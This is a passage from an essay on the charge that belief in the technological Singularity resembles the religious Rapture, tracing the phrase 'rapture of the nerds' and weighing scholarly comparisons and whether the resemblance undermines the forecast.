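Vinge was more suspicious of himself, and thought he had probably come to the subject hoping that logic and technology would lead to conclusions that met "some kind of inner needs". In his contribution to the debate, Yudkowsky argued that the Singularity was both good and almost inevitable. Vinge was moved by this, which made him wary. He observed that many of the most successful ideologies had combined those two claims, whether or not they were true, though he added that sometimes they are.

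Many evangelical Christians in America expect the Rapture, in which Christ will suddenly take the saved up from the earth. More's practical worry was that people would come to think of the Singularity in the same way, especially if they gave it a date and expected others to bring it about. He called such people "Passive Singularitarians". He already knew a distressing number of life-extension enthusiasts who apparently neither exercised nor ate well, because they trusted medicine to cure ageing before they died. He thought even Vinge, who had written of "a throwing away of all the previous rules", came close to encouraging belief in a "Future Rapture".

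Kurzweil said he shared More's dislike of passivity, but suggested that the longing for salvation might not be irrational. Perhaps people had it "precisely to anticipate the Singularity", and religions had hijacked the Singularity rather than the reverse. More asked who could have given people such a longing, and thought it more likely a side effect of their desire to understand and solve problems. Kurzweil replied that the longing was a useful survival tool for a species at the cutting edge of evolution, which would go on to turn the universe's "dumb matter" into intelligence. This reply gave humanity a cosmic destiny, though More had been warning about religious thinking. It also overlooked that natural selection can favour only traits that have already helped their owners survive and reproduce, so it can't prepare a species for an event that has never happened.

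The best-known version of the charge is the phrase "the rapture of the nerds", which people usually credit to the Scottish science-fiction writer Ken MacLeod. Cory Doctorow credited him in a column for Locus (2007), where he called the Singularity a "progressive apocalypse". But in an interview earlier that year, Velcro City Tourist Board's *Science fiction and politics* (2007), MacLeod said that an Extropian, whom he didn't name, had coined the phrase in an article making fun of the movement. MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998) contains a variation, "the Rapture for nerds".

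Other evidence fits MacLeod's account that the critics' favourite insult came from a member of the movement. Williams (1999), in *On our way to the technorapture*, reported that Extropians jokingly used the word "technorapture" for the changes they expected by the 2030s. In *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (Doctorow, Lebkowsky and Newcomb, 2012), an online discussion of the two writers' new novel, *The Rapture of the Nerds*, Stross recalled MacLeod saying that he had picked up the phrase elsewhere, though Stross couldn't remember where.

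Some members took the criticism well. Hanson (2000), in *MacLeod's Cassini Division*, told the Extropians list that "People like us are clearly the bad guys in the book", and that he had found it interesting to see what their worst crimes were. He explained the next day that he wanted to take the novel to heart as a critique of the group. A month later the virtual reality pioneer Jaron Lanier (2000), in *One Half a Manifesto*, attacked the "resplendent dogma" of the digital revolution. He called its believers "cybernetic totalists" and doubted that they had learned scientific scepticism. That description fits some later enthusiasts, though not Hanson. One Facebook group, which expected the Singularity by 2045, asked its members to send messages about it to friends or strangers by 20:45 on the first day of every month.

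### What scholars compared

The religious-studies scholar Robert Geraci examined the resemblance in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He compared the popular books of Moravec and Kurzweil with Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing, and interviewed roboticists, AI researchers and users of the virtual world Second Life. He found that believers in both traditions feel trapped in a divided world and expect to pass into a transcendent one, where they will live forever in glorified bodies. In the technological version, people upload their minds into machines.

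In *The Singularity and the Rapture*, the theologian Ronald Cole-Turner compares transhumanist views with those of popular evangelical authors such as Hal Lindsey, Rick Warren and Rob Bell, because their detailed accounts of the future give some idea of what many Americans believe. The communications scholar David Pucheu begins with nineteenth-century North America, where people already attached hopes about the end of history to communication networks, and follows these ideas to the techno-libertarian communities of California in the 1990s.

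Comparing texts can show that two beliefs are alike, but any two forecasts of sudden and total change will be alike in some ways. A historian may be able to show that one group took its images from another, and interviews can reveal what people hope for. None of these methods can show whether a machine will be able to design a better machine.

Not everyone sees religion and transhumanism as rivals. Some transhumanists are openly religious, including the members of the Mormon Transhumanist Association, and some apocalyptic Christians have added human enhancement to their accounts of the end times.

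### Whether the resemblance counts against the idea

In his 2007 interview, MacLeod defined millenarianism as the recurrent belief in "an imminent, total transformation of life on earth by some superhuman agency". Anyone who expects superintelligence to arrive soon and change everything fits this definition, whether or not they are right, so calling them millenarian doesn't show that they are wrong.

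MacLeod didn't think it could. He had no objection to the Singularity in principle, and pointed out that it happens in his novel. But he suspected that human-level AI was much harder than people supposed, since it had been twenty years away for as long as he could remember. Progress in technology can answer that objection. He also suspected that the idea of the Singularity had become popular as a sophisticated form of millenarianism. He thought its moment had passed, along with other illusions of the years between the fall of the Berlin Wall and the attacks of September 2001. He was mistaken about that, as the statements by Musk and Altman in 2025 and 2026 show.

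Why an idea appeals to people affects how much their confidence should count. Suppose the technical arguments alone persuade someone that a Singularity this century has a 10 per cent chance. She then learns that hundreds of intelligent people are sure of it, and raises her estimate to 30 per cent. Later she finds out that those people would have believed it for its promise of immortality whether or not it was true. Their certainty is therefore not evidence for it, so she should return to 10 per cent. She has no reason to go lower, because the technical arguments are as good as before.

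Some of the comparisons are also loose. *The “Rapture” and the “Singularity” Have Much in Common*, published in the religious magazine First Things the day before a predicted Second Coming, says that believers expect each event at a specific moment. This is true of some Singularitarians, but not of More, or of Kurzweil in his reply to Kelly. The article also counts belief in the Singularity as faith, in the biblical sense of confidence in things hoped for and not seen, but that definition is so broad that it also covers trusting a forecast of good weather for a picnic.

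The predicted dates deserve more suspicion. A participant in the 2012 discussion quoted Kevin Kelly's remark that people who predict a very utopian future always expect it before they die. Max More's best guess was about 2050, when he would be in his eighties or nineties, and he openly hoped that this was too pessimistic. If wishful thinking leads forecasters to choose earlier dates, they should move them later, but this is no reason to think that the Singularity will never happen. Wishful thinking is also a poor explanation of why people like Vinge thought the Singularity might kill everyone, although apocalyptic religion has always predicted terrors too.

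Yudkowsky's supporters could answer that God brings about the Rapture, whereas they had to build Friendly AI themselves and might fail. This answer distinguishes them from More's Passive Singularitarians, but not from every religious movement, since some Christians have believed that people must improve the world before Christ returns.

A better test is whether believers say what would prove them wrong. Yudkowsky gave dates for the Singularity, and they have passed without one. Vinge described what people would see if progress in software stalled. But someone who insists that nothing can be known about the future after superintelligence can give that answer to every objection, whether the critic doubts the utopia or fears a catastrophe. Williams noticed in 1999 that the internet was full of clever people trying to imagine things "that they'll immediately tell you nobody can imagine". Sandberg's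 comparison with the Will of God criticized this habit. The charge of religion is fairest against the strong claim of unpredictability, and people can give up that claim and still expect superintelligence.
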